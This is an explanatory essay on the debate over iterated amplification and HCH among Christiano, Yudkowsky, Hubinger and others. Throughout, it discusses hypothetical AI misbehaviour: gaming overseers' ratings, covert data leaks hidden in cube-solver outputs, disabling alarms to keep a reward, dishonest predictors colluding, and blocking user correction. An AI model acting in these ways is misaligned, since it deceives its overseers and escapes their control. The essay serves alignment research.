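Imitation and approval-maximisation differ when the ratings contain mistakes. Suppose the human gives an accurate economic forecast 95 out of 100, but a strange piece of text would confuse them into giving it 100. If nobody in HCH would ever write that text, a perfect imitator won't produce it, but a perfect approval-maximiser always will. The person who asked for the forecast will then use that text to judge a bigger question.

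Hubinger thought this kind of gaming extremely likely, because people already game each other's approval all the time. Yudkowsky also distrusted approval signals. Hubinger thought a model with an incentive to fool its overseer may also become more likely to hide facts or obscure its own workings. Developers would notice if its bad ideas failed quickly, but if they took years to fail, approval might look like the better method for a long time. He granted that approval might really be better in one respect, since a model could find ideas no human would have had, and people are often better at recognising good ideas than at producing them.

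One possible repair is to have the human answer first and then rate the model's answer by how close it is to their own. In principle, this makes HCH the optimum again. Hubinger was sceptical because the human still reads the model's answer, which could change how they think about the rating.

Christiano suggested a different defence in *Approval directed agents*. Each step of Arthur's internal reasoning could also be one that Hugh would approve of. Arthur then wouldn't look for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh wouldn't approve of that. But Christiano acknowledged that this fails if developers find Arthur by searching through possible agents and testing only their behaviour. They would have little control over what happened inside such an agent. Training a neural network on ratings has much the same weakness.

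Saunders thought approval-based amplification could be outer aligned too, and Wei Dai presumed that Christiano agreed. Saunders said he still needed to give a fuller argument for why it wouldn't fail.

### Search inside the tree

Saunders also doubted that imitation avoids the problem. Posting under a shortened name, William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, compared two ways of training a model on a question:

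1. Imitation starts with the model's current answer. The amplified system rates it against another possible answer, keeps the better one, and repeats this many times. The model then trains to give the final answer.
2. Reinforcement learning samples an answer from the model and has the amplified system rate it. It then adjusts the model according to the rating.

With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, both end with the highest-rated answer. Someone in HCH could run the first procedure, and a perfect imitator of that person would be a perfect approval-maximiser. Saunders, the commenter from the last section, argued that HCH could contain the optimisation that worried Hubinger in other schemes.

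Wei Dai and Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, objected that the first procedure isn't imitation. Shah pointed out that if you replace the rating with any other reward, you get ordinary reinforcement learning. Real imitation would mean asking the amplified system the question many times and training on its answers. Wei Dai added that if the amplified system searched only a little, the model should learn to do the same. Hubinger agreed and classed both of Saunders's procedures as approval-based.

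Saunders replied that he meant imitating a human who is free to do anything, including search. Someone would have to work out what a "safe limited search" is before designers could forbid dangerous search.

The danger depends heavily on how much the people search. Suppose one answer in a million fools the rater. A person who compares ten random candidates comes across such an answer about once in 100,000 questions. A training run that samples a billion answers comes across about a thousand, and makes each of them more likely. But a tree that runs 100,000 of the small searches can also expect to find one. Careful imitation therefore reduces the danger a lot for any single question, but less for a very large tree.

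Christiano thought a competitive system must be able to search for the highest-rated action anyway, so developers have to fix the flaws in the rater whichever training signal they use. Wei Dai replied that such a search is likely to be safer when the overseer runs it, because the overseer knows the situation and can decide how many candidates to try and which kinds to avoid. In reinforcement learning, the designer has to choose precautions in advance and apply them everywhere.

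Developers could also limit how far training moves the model from an attempted imitation. One option is a quantiliser, which picks at random from, say, the best-rated 1% of the imitator's answers. This makes any answer at most 100 times more likely. If one in a million of the imitator's answers fools the rater, at most one in 10,000 of the quantiliser's will. Wei Dai worried that a quantiliser would also miss the best plans most of the time.

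### Informed oversight

To stop a model from gaming its ratings, Christiano wanted an overseer that is smarter than the model and can also see how the model reached its answer. He explained in Arbital's *Informed oversight* why being smarter is not enough. Suppose a strong overseer B rewards a weaker agent A with B(y), which is B's estimate of U(y), the true value of an output y. Maximising this reward is equivalent to maximising U only if A can't predict where B's estimates are wrong. But A produced y, so it may have information about y that B lacks.

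Christiano gave the example of an agent that has to draw an original picture but can cheat by copying an existing one with a few changes. An overseer who sees only the result would have to compare it with every picture in existence to rule this out. If the agent consulted the original while drawing, the overseer can detect the copying from a record of what the agent looked at. But if it memorised the picture during training, the evidence is somewhere in its parameters, and the overseer needs tools to find it. Developers could train the agent to explain itself, but this conflicts with training it to get high ratings, because a helpful explanation may lower its rating.

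Wei Dai asked why the overseer couldn't just give a low rating to anything it didn't understand. Christiano replied that some actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover, and a system that never took them would fall behind. If the overseer instead accepts an action because it seemed to work, the original problem returns. For example, an agent whose reward depends on whether its owner sees any attacks on a computer might disable the alarms instead of stopping the attacks.

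The ideal overseer knows everything the model knows, so when it rates one action above another, the model has no private information that would show the rating to be wrong. Amplification is supposed to provide such an overseer. But training gives the model a lot of knowledge that nobody has written down, and Christiano admitted that it was far from obvious how the overseer could capture it all.

Christiano saw no advantage in avoiding reinforcement learning, because he thought developers would need informed oversight anyway. Even a model trained by imitation can develop goals of its own, so someone has to check for them. Hubinger also wanted this check, but he preferred to keep it separate from teaching the answers. The model would learn its answers by imitation, and the overseer would only verify that its reasoning was open to inspection. Wei Dai was much more optimistic about this version,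 because when the overseer's ratings also teach the answers, the model can exploit flaws in how the overseer judges any kind of answer.

He also pointed out that an exploit can arise without a scheming model. A model thinking about an unrelated topic might produce a line of thought that triggers a flaw in the overseer, and training would then reinforce it because it scored well. An overseer who searched the model's reasoning for bad intentions would find none. Hubinger expected training to change models slowly enough for an earlier model, working with a human, to notice an exploit as it developed. Developers could then go back to the last version that passed inspection and retrain from there. He conceded that what the overseer should look for was still a very open question.

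### Combining the two

Some of Hubinger's fallback options use ratings but keep approval-maximisers out of the tree. Developers would first train a model by imitation until it approximated HCH, then use reinforcement learning to train a second model to give answers that the first rates highly. The first model, as judge, would consult only imitated people, whereas every judge in max-HCH relies on approval-maximisers. But the second model could still learn to exploit any flaw in the judge, including places where the imitation was poor.

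The imitation of HCH could also judge a debate between two other models. Christiano considered amplification with ratings very similar to debate, because in both a judge compares two answers by asking about smaller points. He thought debate's main advantage was how it selects those points. A mistake deep in an amplification tree may never come up in training, but a debater who gains from exposing it can steer the argument towards it. With an HCH model as judge, the debaters could presumably use arguments too long for one person to follow.

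Another hybrid infers a reward function from the amplified human's behaviour and trains a model to maximise it. The model learns the human's values but not their methods, so a weaker model can find its own method. The clumsy robot could learn that towers should stay up, and so stack its blocks slowly. But Christiano noted that someone who always builds perfect towers gives no evidence about whether a robot that can't make a tower both tall and stable should prefer height or stability. The robot might also find a way to score well that the person would never have considered, and the reward function would then be applied to behaviour unlike any of the examples it was inferred from.

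Developers can also choose a different training signal for each step of a task. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, which sets out Ought's later position, describes a system that answers questions by searching the web. One network writes the search queries, another picks relevant passages and a third shortens the answer. Each trains on human demonstrations or feedback. If developers instead trained the query writer on ratings of the final answer, it could learn to find sources that persuade the rater, whether or not they are accurate. Rating each query separately makes this harder, though the rater still has to recognise a good query.

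## Yudkowsky's case that exact imitation is too hard and rough imitation unsafe

Hubinger's safety argument depends on exact imitation, which Yudkowsky had already questioned in the critique MIRI published in 2018. He accepted that an exact copy of a good person would be as good as the person. But he thought anything able to produce such a copy would already be dangerous, and that a rougher copy could lose the person's good intentions without anyone noticing.

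Yudkowsky presented this as a problem of fitting the parts of the scheme together. Designers have to choose whom to imitate, how closely, how powerful a learner to use, and how much human labour and computing to use. When he raised a difficulty with one choice, he thought Christiano's answer made another choice harder, and he couldn't find a set of choices that worked together. In practice, he expected that developers would never start if they waited until they had enough resources, would fail if they used AIs too weak to imitate people, and would be killed if they used a superintelligence.

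Yudkowsky wrote the critique quickly and warned that he might be attacking a straw version of the plan. Christiano replied that the difficulties were legitimate and that he largely agreed with Yudkowsky's description of them, but not with his description of Christiano's current views.

### Whom to imitate

Yudkowsky called some people reasonably aligned. He said he would be more or less content to give Christiano or Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, "the keys to the universe", and would expect to get the keys back later. He also believed that a civilisation of long-lived Christianos could do good things, although it might still go wrong as civilisations do.

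But the model learns from examples of people at work, and developers can't collect enough examples if each one takes a month. As Yudkowsky understood the plan, each copy therefore works for a single day. He also understood that a realistic version would start with agents less able than the average person. He doubted that people with an IQ of 90 who each lived for one day would ever invent fire or the wheel, however many of them there were. (Whether such people could invent advanced mathematics, and whether they would understand what their "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" was doing as a whole, became disputes of their own.)

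The original person's ability matters because nothing else in the loop can make up for a lack of it. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network for Go that finds a slightly better move the longer it runs. Someone trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 steps, runs the second for another 200 steps, and trains again. If the original network stops improving after 300 steps, the later networks only reach the same mediocre move faster.

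Christiano agreed that amplification can't do better than letting the human think for as long as they like. He didn't consider this a strong objection because he thought people would eventually converge on good enough answers, even with little time each.

### X and only X

Yudkowsky wanted exact copies because of a problem he called "X-and-only-X". Developers can often test whether an output does some job, X, but they have no comparable test for whether the system aimed at X alone when it produced the output.

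In his example, X is a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. Developers can run the program on scrambled cubes, check the solutions and count the moves, which gives them a loss function to train on. But the program might also vary its use of the computer's memory so that the circuits emit mobile phone signals, which could leak information from a machine its owners believed was isolated. This program would get the same score as one that only solves cubes, because it solves them just as well.

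The developers could put a radio receiver next to the computer, but that would only rule out this one trick. Many scrambled cubes have more than one shortest solution, so a program could choose between two of them according to a secret code and send one bit per cube. Ten thousand test cubes would carry a message of about 1,250 characters, and every solution would still be as short as possible. Nobody can list every possible side effect in advance, so the loss function can't include them all.

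Exact imitation avoids this problem. If a person asked for a cube solver would write an ordinary one, an exact copy of that person would write the same program. The copy's outputs have exactly the same properties as the person's, so nobody needs a list of things to look for. Yudkowsky was excited about Christiano's approach for this reason. Under standard methods, a careless team can plug in the test for X and start training, while a careful team must first solve new basic problems. He thought such difficulties could easily add two years to a project.

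Christiano described the problem slightly differently. Training selects only for X, but a system pursuing another goal, Y, may also be good at X. Selecting hard for X can therefore produce a system whose actions serve both. This is close to what Hubinger and colleagues later called an inner alignment failure. Christiano agreed that perfect imitation would avoid this problem, but he considered it implausible and said his approach didn't rely on it. He hoped that informed oversight would expose actions aimed at Y, and that other techniques would find situations where a model was likely to behave badly, or show that it wouldn't. He thought both were hard, but hadn't yet seen a reason to be very pessimistic about either.

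One such technique is adversarial training, in which people or programs look for inputs that make a model fail and then train the model on them. *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022) describes an early test. One model suggested continuations of a text, and a second had to filter out any in which somebody was hurt. People, some using a software tool, searched for injuries that the filter missed. The researchers found they could set the filter very conservatively. But a reader can recognise a written description of an injury and couldn't recognise phone signals from a computer's memory, so success at this task is weak evidence about the harder one.

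Other researchers have looked for a direct test of what a system is aiming at. *Optimization, speculations on the X and only X problem* suggests comparing two explanations of a system's behaviour. One treats the system as pursuing some goal and the other as running an arbitrary program, with more weight on simple goals and simple programs. But each set of explanations contains a copy of the other, since some programs pursue goals and a goal can be to produce a particular program's output. tsvibt (2022), in *The conceptual Doppelgänger problem*, considered whether a mind might be safe if all its thoughts used concepts like our own, so that an observer could see when it was thinking about a coffee cup. This would help only if the mind had no second, hidden set of concepts that served the same purpose.

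### Three kinds of near miss

Yudkowsky thought that how quickly an inexact copy loses the protection depends on what "nearly exact" means, and he considered three possibilities.

Closeness could be measured by the distance between the copy's outputs and the person's. Euclidean distance, for example, treats each output as a list of numbers and takes the square root of the sum of the squared differences. But two outputs can be very close and still do different things. Changing one "<" to "<=" in a program of 10,000 characters leaves 99.99% of the program unchanged, yet it may let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory. Random errors would seldom have such an effect, but a clever adversary limited to a few changes would choose ones that do. Yudkowsky therefore expected the guarantee to fail very quickly under this kind of closeness.

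The copy could instead behave exactly like a Christiano who was five IQ points duller. Yudkowsky thought this would keep the guarantee fairly well, because a slightly duller Christiano still wouldn't hide a transmitter in a cube solver. But the lower intelligence has to be the only error, and the developers have to know that it is. Ordinary loss functions don't measure this kind of closeness. The duller Christiano might write a completely different program from the real one's, which could be further from it in Euclidean distance than a sabotaged copy would be.

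The last possibility was a copy that passes the Turing test, meaning that a human judge can't tell it from a person. Yudkowsky thought this standard would lose the guarantee, because passing the test rules out only the side effects that a human can detect. A cube solver with a hidden transmitter would pass if the judge didn't find the transmitter. For the same reason, he didn't think people could make a superintelligence safe by reading its outputs before using them.

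A reader of the forum copy of MIRI's text thought this conflated disguised harmful plans with small flaws that nobody can see. If Christiano wouldn't disguise a harmful plan, the reader argued, then a copy that did so would be making a gross error, and a very faithful copy shouldn't make gross errors. The reader worried much less about the small flaws. This reply is reasonable if fidelity means that the copy thinks like Christiano. But a judge in a Turing test sees only what the copy writes, and a system with quite different aims could write what Christiano would write until it had a reason not to.

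Christiano wanted the imitations' errors to be harmless. He said his argument for alignment depended on models not doing "problematic optimization", and that imperfect imitations could meet this condition if informed oversight and his other techniques worked. Such models would make many mistakes and might not be competent, which amplification would have to deal with, but being much less intelligent than a person wouldn't make them misaligned. When one commenter accused him of claiming to have removed all the pressure towards misalignment, Christiano answered that this was his goal and that he hadn't claimed to have reached it.

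Alex Zhu, another commenter, thought Christiano could also aim for less than a faithful copy of someone's values. It might be enough to train assistants that accept correction, help significantly and avoid catastrophes. Zhu and Christiano had discussed whether humans could learn to be such assistants for aliens. Zhu doubted it at first, because humans would have to learn so many details of alien life to avoid a disaster. He later became more hopeful, since there don't seem to be many ways to cause an existential catastrophe and most are easy to recognise. He still wasn't sure that such an assistant would never manipulate people by accident.

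### How powerful an exact imitator has to be

Yudkowsky thought it obvious that copying someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. He thought it would be easier to build a program that could beat Shūsaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese Go master, than one whose games a scholar couldn't distinguish from Shūsaku's. Eli Tyre, a reader, explained that there are many ways to be as good as someone at a task but very few ways to be indistinguishable from them. Similarly, a person is much smarter than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper, because imitating one takes all the calculator's abilities on top of the person's own.

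AlphaGo Zero supports half of the comparison. It became stronger than any human player without studying human games, so a program can outplay people without being able to pass for one.

By the same reasoning, an AI that passed a strict Turing test would probably have to be smarter than any human. Perfect imitation requires even more, because the learner must be able to represent something equivalent to an entire human brain. In later rounds, it must imitate the human together with their assistants. Yudkowsky did not see how such a learner could be less than superintelligent.

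Developers could then build dangerous AI some time before they could build an exact imitator, and their rivals might not wait. The developers also couldn't use amplification to make the imitator safe, because amplification can't begin until the imitator exists. They would be trying to get honest copies of people out of an unaligned superintelligence. Yudkowsky thought they would have to isolate it extremely strictly, and couldn't even let it choose which questions to ask people. Not choosing its questions would slow its learning, since a learner usually needs fewer examples if it can ask about whatever it's unsure of. If the developers could align the superintelligence some other way first, the scheme's safety would depend on that method.

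Yudkowsky worried that if developers settled for a rougher copy and a weaker learner, they would have to lower the standard a long way before the learner became harmless. By then the copy might not be intelligent, human or known to be aligned. Even copies of people with an IQ of 90 would have to stay sensible inside an enormous and very strange organisation. He thought any AI able to produce them could also get things past its developers unnoticed.

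Christiano "totally" agreed that exact imitation is harder than superior performance, and gave this as a reason not to rely on exact imitation. He added that he would largely accept that he was doomed if Yudkowsky could convince him that either informed oversight or reliable worst-case behaviour was impossible.

Christiano did not accept that developers have to begin with a superintelligence. In the discussion under the forum copy, he objected that Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares tended to assume a huge gap between the system in training and its overseer. He argued that developers will have a fairly intelligent system before they have a very intelligent one, and can use the first to supervise the second. Even if amplification failed to keep the overseer ahead of the model, he thought the overseer would be only a little less smart. On this view, the first imitator can be weak and full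 of errors, as long as its errors are harmless. Yudkowsky would presumably reply that no one has shown how to keep them harmless as the models improve.

Another commenter questioned whether a powerful imitator would be dangerous. Programs that learn to fit data are already better than people at some kinds of prediction, such as forecasting stock prices, and they don't try to escape from their computers. The commenter asked why a superhuman predictor of brains should be different. Yudkowsky's argument needs the extra premise that a learner good enough to copy a whole person will have aims of its own. Cohen and Hutter later disputed two other arguments of his, from 2008 and 2023, that imitators could be dangerous.

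Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2022, when large language models were learning from human writing. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, he argued that words record only the surface of human thought and that no dataset contains the rest. He thought it hard and probably impossible to make a powerful system purely by imitating words, unless the system was powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", and then it would no longer work the way human thought does. This is the same dilemma, with a reason why a model might match what people write without being like them internally.

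### A million predictors

In an earlier conversation, Christiano had suggested a way to use powerful predictors that nobody trusts. Yudkowsky remembered it as follows:

1. Train a million predictors that differ enough for at least one of them to have faithful prediction as its only goal.
2. Compare what they predict a human will do, and look for large disagreements.
3. When they disagree, ask a real human and see which predictors were right.
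4. Expel the unfaithful ones.

A dishonest predictor might behave perfectly for years. But when it misbehaved, its predictions would differ from the honest predictor's, and the developers could pause the system and collect more human answers.

Yudkowsky pointed out that running a million predictors takes a million times as much computation as running one. Christiano agreed that a millionfold slowdown would be fatal, but he had hoped to reduce it, for example by training a single system to represent the whole collection implicitly. He also said that using many predictors was one possible approach, not a necessary part of the plan. By 2018 he had become pessimistic about using many predictors, partly because even a million probably wouldn't be enough. He had more hope for verification, which means trying to prove that a model never behaves badly, and for looking inside models to see how they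 reach their answers.

The amount of human labour was a separate problem. Suppose that the full tree of people would exchange the equivalent of a quadrillion messages, and that a dishonest predictor can corrupt the result by attacking a billion of them. If it assigns a one-in-a-million probability to a fake it chooses for each of those billion messages, a thousand fakes will get through on average.

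Probabilities have to add up to one, so the predictor has to take that millionth from the messages a human might really send. Whenever a human answers one of these messages, the dishonest predictor will have given the answer only 999,999 millionths of the probability that an honest predictor gave it. Its odds against the honest predictor shrink by this fraction each time. After a million answers, they have shrunk to

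(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37

of what they were, a fall by a factor of about 2.7. Each answer takes a person a day.

| Human answers | Fall in the dishonest predictor's odds | Labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.7-fold | 2,700 person-years |
| 7 million | 1,100-fold | 19,000 person-years |
| 14 million | 1.2 million-fold | 38,000 person-years |

Seven million answers would do for a single suspect, but Yudkowsky thought that a million of them would require 14 million, because some will be lucky. Suppose that each predictor bets nearly everything on ten events that are as unpredictable as coin flips. About a thousand of the million will get all ten right, and each will gain a lead of about 1,000 to 1 over an honest predictor that rated every outcome at 50%. The first seven million answers cancel this lead and the next seven million produce odds of 1,000 to 1 the other way. (With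 twenty flips, about one predictor would gain a lead of a million to one, and the total would rise to 21 million.)

He suspected that the developers would need 14 million answers for each bad predictor. At a day per answer, nearly a million bad predictors would take everyone alive almost five years. The estimates also depend on how long each copy works. If a good answer took a month instead of a day, even seven million answers would take more than 580,000 person-years.

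All these figures assume that humans are only asked about messages under attack. Only one message in a million is under attack, so checking messages at random would take a million times as many answers. The developers therefore have to find out where the predictors disagree, and Yudkowsky couldn't see how to do this without a table of the probabilities that each predictor gives to every possible message. No such table could exist, because there are about 10¹⁴³ possible messages of 100 characters, even using only letters and spaces.

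Language models remove part of this difficulty. They assign a probability to each next word, and multiplying these gives the probability of a whole message, so developers can score a human's answer without a table. Developers still have to find the rare messages on which two predictors differ. Yudkowsky acknowledged that he might be missing a mathematical trick. In a later note, he added that he might have found a more efficient method, in which one network generates messages and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones, but he expected this method to fail for imperfect imitations.

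Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, the developers would need only O(1) answers per bad predictor, a fixed number that doesn't grow with the size of the problem. He didn't say how to achieve this. He called it a tricky maths problem, but not a very scary one compared with the others they faced.

Imperfect imitation makes the test much worse, because honest predictors also get things wrong. Suppose the honest predictor is slightly less skilled than the dishonest one and gives the human's real answers 1% less probability. The dishonest predictor loses a millionth on each answer, while the honest one loses a hundredth. After about 700 answers, the odds are 1,000 to 1 against the honest predictor, and the developers expel it. Yudkowsky said he saw no obvious way to run such a scheme with imperfect imitations. Christiano thought they could probably solve this problem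 too, since in his experience such problems are either impossible or far easier than most of alignment.

In a list that MIRI published in 2022, Yudkowsky added that schemes for playing AIs off against each other stop working once the AIs can reason about each other's code, because they can then probably behave as a single agent. A predictor with no goal except faithful prediction wouldn't join in, so the others would still disagree with it. But if that predictor was imperfect, the others could all give the same false answer, and the developers might take the honest predictor's dissent for a mistake.

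### What Yudkowsky wanted to see

Yudkowsky ended with a list of things that would have made him take a practical interest in capability amplification. He used D for the amount of imperfection that the scheme allows. A D-imitation is a copy of a person with that much error. A DD-imitation is a copy, again with that much error, of an amplified system whose parts are already D-imitations. In iterated amplification, the first trained model is a D-imitation and the later ones are DD-imitations. He wanted to believe all of the following:

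1. Developers can build AIs that are able to learn both kinds of imitation before some other, unaligned AI ends the world.
2. Both kinds reliably preserve the goodness of the people they copy, despite the errors.
3. Enough D-imitations working together can perform a "pivotal act", a feat large enough to protect the world from later AIs, and their good intentions control what the whole system does. DD-imitations preserve this too.
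4. Developers can either trust one AI to do the imitating or get faithful imitations from a group of AIs that they mostly don't trust.

Yudkowsky asked why developers who could trust one such AI wouldn't use the same method to align a powerful AI directly. If they relied on a group, they would have to do without giant tables, and they could use a trusted judge only if they could say where it came from. They would also have to manage with very few human answers. He suggested that they might be able to vet 100 people as trustworthy, which he already considered a huge demand. Those 100 people would need about 190 years to supply seven million answers.

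The alternative was a project with millions of people, most of them not vetted, run by a government that could be trusted with it. Yudkowsky didn't believe such governments existed. But he didn't want the discussion to become political, so he said that a plan that worked under "a moderately utopian world government" would already have impressed him. Christiano answered that their disagreement was almost entirely technical, and that needing a million people wouldn't be a dealbreaker for him.

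Yudkowsky's last requirement was that the scheme should be something like 20 times slower than its competitors, not a million times. Christiano was stricter and thought even a tenfold slowdown was "almost totally doomed". His limit rules out running even ten full-sized predictors side by side. It also limits how much computation developers can use for oversight. If an overseer uses 100 times as much computation per answer as the model and inspects one answer in 100, it doubles the system's total computation, which might be acceptable. But in Yudkowsky's example, it would inspect only about ten of the thousand fake messages and would have to recognise at least one in time. Hubinger was willing to accept a constant factor but didn't say how large it could be.

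Rohin Shah, who summarised the exchange for his newsletter, worried most that exact imitation would be difficult and that small agents might not become highly capable by working together. He was somewhat optimistic that informed oversight could make up for imperfect imitation if researchers had good tools for understanding a model's internals. He was much less optimistic if they had to rely on verification, which he didn't expect to work for very large systems.

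Yudkowsky concluded that the scheme couldn't produce an aligned and powerful AI unless the developers already had an aligned superintelligence. Christiano thought that the hardest of these problems would affect any approach to alignment that used large-scale machine learning, and that MIRI's more theoretical research mostly postponed them. Yudkowsky couldn't name a MIRI paper that would align a powerful AI either. He thought people rarely had ideas that directly addressed even one of the difficulties, and he recommended giving Christiano as much money as he could use.

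## Whether a tree of well-meaning people stays well-meaning

Suppose training worked perfectly and produced a model that answers every question exactly as HCH would. Yudkowsky's doubts about copying people would no longer matter, but he also objected that the tree as a whole might do harm even if everyone in it meant well.

### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle imagined a man who speaks only English, sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese and get sensible answers back, though the man doesn't understand a word. Searle used this to argue that running a program isn't enough to produce understanding. Yudkowsky disagreed in the critique MIRI published, saying that the room as a whole can understand Chinese even though the man can't. The man's own taste in food also has no effect when someone asks the room to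 order dinner in Chinese. If his ignorance and tastes don't carry over to the room, his good intentions may not either.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano what a large group of small aligned agents would look like. Christiano described people who live for a single day and pass around each other's phone numbers, with nobody aware of the overall picture. Yudkowsky called this a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy", and Christiano seemed to find the name amusing and perhaps not unfair.

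The objection is clearest for a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape. Good people could carry out every step by hand, and the machine would still do whatever its program specified. Letting them write a different symbol when they disapproved wouldn't help, because they wouldn't know what any symbol was for. Yudkowsky imagined people who could learn algebra in a day, working inside a system that used Hessian-free optimisation, an advanced method of training neural networks. They couldn't tell whether the system was using the method for good or evil, because they wouldn't understand the method or the plans that relied on it.

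This shows that a system made of aligned parts isn't necessarily aligned, but not that HCH is misaligned. Yudkowsky wanted Christiano to name a further true assumption that would guarantee that aligned parts make an aligned whole.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He argued that misalignment "isn't a thing that magically happens", but comes from particular optimisation pressures. Optimisation means searching through many possibilities for those that do well by some standard. He wanted to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without introducing harmful optimisation, and repeat. If a thousand people each add up one column of figures, the total may be wrong, but no part of the process searches for the most damaging wrong total.

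This gives Yudkowsky the extra assumption he asked for, but someone still has to make it true, and good intentions may not be enough. Christiano gave an example in *Universality and security amplification*. A person in the tree wants to help a user and asks one assistant, "What does the user want?" The assistant describes the user's values, and the person asks another assistant what behaviour is best according to that description. Both questions seem harmless, but the description is only a guess, and the second assistant optimises for it. If the guess is wrong, the best way to satisfy it may be to keep the user from finding out, since the user would want to change it.

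Christiano called such behaviour incorrigible. Corrigibility is, roughly, a willingness to be corrected. In his use, a corrigible agent is honest, volunteers useful information, follows instructions and keeps the user in control. In a later exchange with Wei Dai, he suggested telling the second assistant that the description is only a best guess and asking what to do in light of that. The assistant then has a reason to check the guess with the user first, and should also reject any plan that includes stopping the user from interfering. It seemed possible to Christiano that all of the tree's optimisation could be done in this spirit, but he wasn't sure.

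He accepted that "being sensible" wouldn't be enough, because the people would also have to know which kinds of optimisation make a group incorrigible. He expected this to go well mainly because he expected researchers to make progress on the theory. He explained what a safe tree would have to avoid, but didn't show that careful people would know how to avoid it.

### How harmful optimisation could get in

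One way a tree of well-meaning people could go wrong is by searching for whatever its own judges rate highest, as Saunders described. People sometimes solve problems with a flash of insight that they can't explain or break into smaller tasks, and a tree could make up for this by generating a huge number of candidate solutions and checking each one. Christiano hoped that the tree could devote far more work to checking than to searching, which would make the checkers harder to fool. For example, separate people would check a bridge design's cables, foundations and load calculations. But if they all rely on the same faulty formula, a large enough search will find bad designs that pass because of the error.

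The tree may also use theories that nobody in it understands. Suppose people look for a program that predicts the weather and find a very long one that works well. They can carry out its steps by hand, like the people running the Turing machine, without knowing why it works. The program might contain something with goals of its own, which predicts accurately until a false prediction would be useful to it. Christiano's defence was that such a program would have to work out how to subvert the tree, and that people could find this reasoning by examining its steps. He argued that this needn't lead to ever harder searches, because the examiners would only need searches like those the program had done. This assumes that people can divide up the task of understanding the program. If they can't, they would have to do without the program.

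Ideas can also spread through the tree because people are likely to pass them on. Suppose each person asks two subquestions, and an idea has a 60% chance of getting into each one. On average, a person with the idea then passes it to 1.2 others, and about 38 people will have it twenty levels further down. If the chance is 40%, the average is 0.8 and the idea soon dies out. Versions that people are more likely to pass on will become more common, whether or not they are true. One commenter expected the most successful versions to look like exaggerated ordinary human nature. A text that brainwashed its readers might stop working if someone copied it slightly wrong, whereas people tend to repair a garbled version of an idea that already appeals to them.

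A single message could also corrupt a person directly. Christiano defined an attack as a series of messages that makes someone stop cooperating. It might be a misleading philosophical argument or a threat, such as an apparently sound proof that the reader will be tortured forever unless they give a certain answer. Someone who believed it might then pass it on. The tree could come across an attack in its own research, or an enemy could send one. Wei Dai pointed out that a rival AI could search for a message that looked innocent to the person at the top of the tree but led someone further down to an adversarial question. The tree would then be harmed by a search that none of its members had carried out.

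People in the tree may also decide to mislead us even if no one has deceived them. Another commenter pointed out that a person who wouldn't do something might do it if they had a trillion dollars. Someone in HCH has vastly more resources than the person who provided the training data. They might share our values and still mislead us because they concluded that there was no time to persuade us honestly before some disaster.

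### Voting against random failures

Christiano split the problem of keeping the group corrigible into two parts. One is reliability amplification, which combines several people who are probably corrigible into a group that fails less often. He imagined that he might feel "an irresistible urge to watch the world burn" on one day in a million, while the group might fail on perhaps one day in a billion. In his basic version, three copies of a person discuss what to do and each proposes an action. They then vote for every proposal they approve of, and the group picks at random from the proposals with the most votes.

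A simple majority vote shows how much this could help. Suppose that a task takes 1,000 calls, each of which is one question to one person. Every call has an independent 1% chance of failing, and a single failure ruins the result. The chance that all of them succeed is

0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.00004, or 0.004%

Now ask three copies each time and take the majority answer. This fails only if at least two copies fail, which has a probability of

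3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

The chance that all 1,000 votes succeed is then about 74%. Many mistakes are harmless or get noticed further up the tree, so requiring every call to succeed is too strict for arithmetic slips. The requirement is more realistic when the failure is a person who has turned against the group and can corrupt others.

The calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which is a strange assumption about copies of the same person. Suppose that one failure in ten is shared, so that one call in 1,000 contains something that fools every copy. No number of votes can then raise the chance of success above 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

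| Copies asked at each call | All failures independent | One failure in ten shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| 3 | 74% | 29% |
| 5 | 99% | 37% |
| 101 | Over 99.9% | 37% |

An attacker makes this much worse, because the attacker chooses the question. If a clever argument would persuade Christiano to sabotage the group, it would also persuade ten copies of him. Voting can also do harm on a hard question. If each copy independently has a 60% chance of failing, a majority of three fails about 65% of the time. Dung and Mai raise the same issue for whole alignment techniques in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, asking whether different safety measures fail independently or together.

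Voting has problems even without shared errors. Most interesting questions have many good answers, so three honest copies may give three different ones, and they need some way to recognise each other's answers as good. If one member is unaligned and much more intelligent than the others, it may sway the vote between two honest proposals towards the one with a flaw that the others can't see.

Amplification also adds chances to fail. If an answer takes 100 calls and any failure spoils it, it is up to 100 times as likely to go wrong as a single call. If the failure rate starts at 1%, a vote of three reduces it to 0.03%, but the next round of amplification raises it to about 3%. If it starts at 0.1%, the vote reduces it to 0.0003% and the next round raises it only to 0.03%. So voting can offset the failures that amplification adds only if people are reliable enough to begin with.

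### Splitting up dangerous messages

Security amplification deals with attacks that would work on every copy. It tries to build a group that is harder to attack than any of its members. Christiano's main idea was to keep anyone from reading enough of a message to be corrupted by it.

He gave the example of a person who fails badly on seeing the words "not playing solitaire". Under what he called meta-execution, nobody would read the whole phrase, but the tree as a whole would still work out its meaning. One copy might know only that the input is a string of characters and have others divide it into words. Each word goes to a different copy, who can answer questions about it. Another copy then learns that the input means something lacks a certain property, and passes on references to the thing and the property without looking at either. The attacker now has to get someone inside the tree to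 produce the phrase, and the people can make this harder by randomly varying their wording.

For this to work, splitting a question has to make it simpler. Christiano proposed measuring complexity by imagining that someone picks questions at random. Half the time, they pick a question and then pick one of the N subquestions that would come up in answering it. If μ(Q) is the chance of ending up with question Q, its complexity is

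k(Q) = −log μ(Q)

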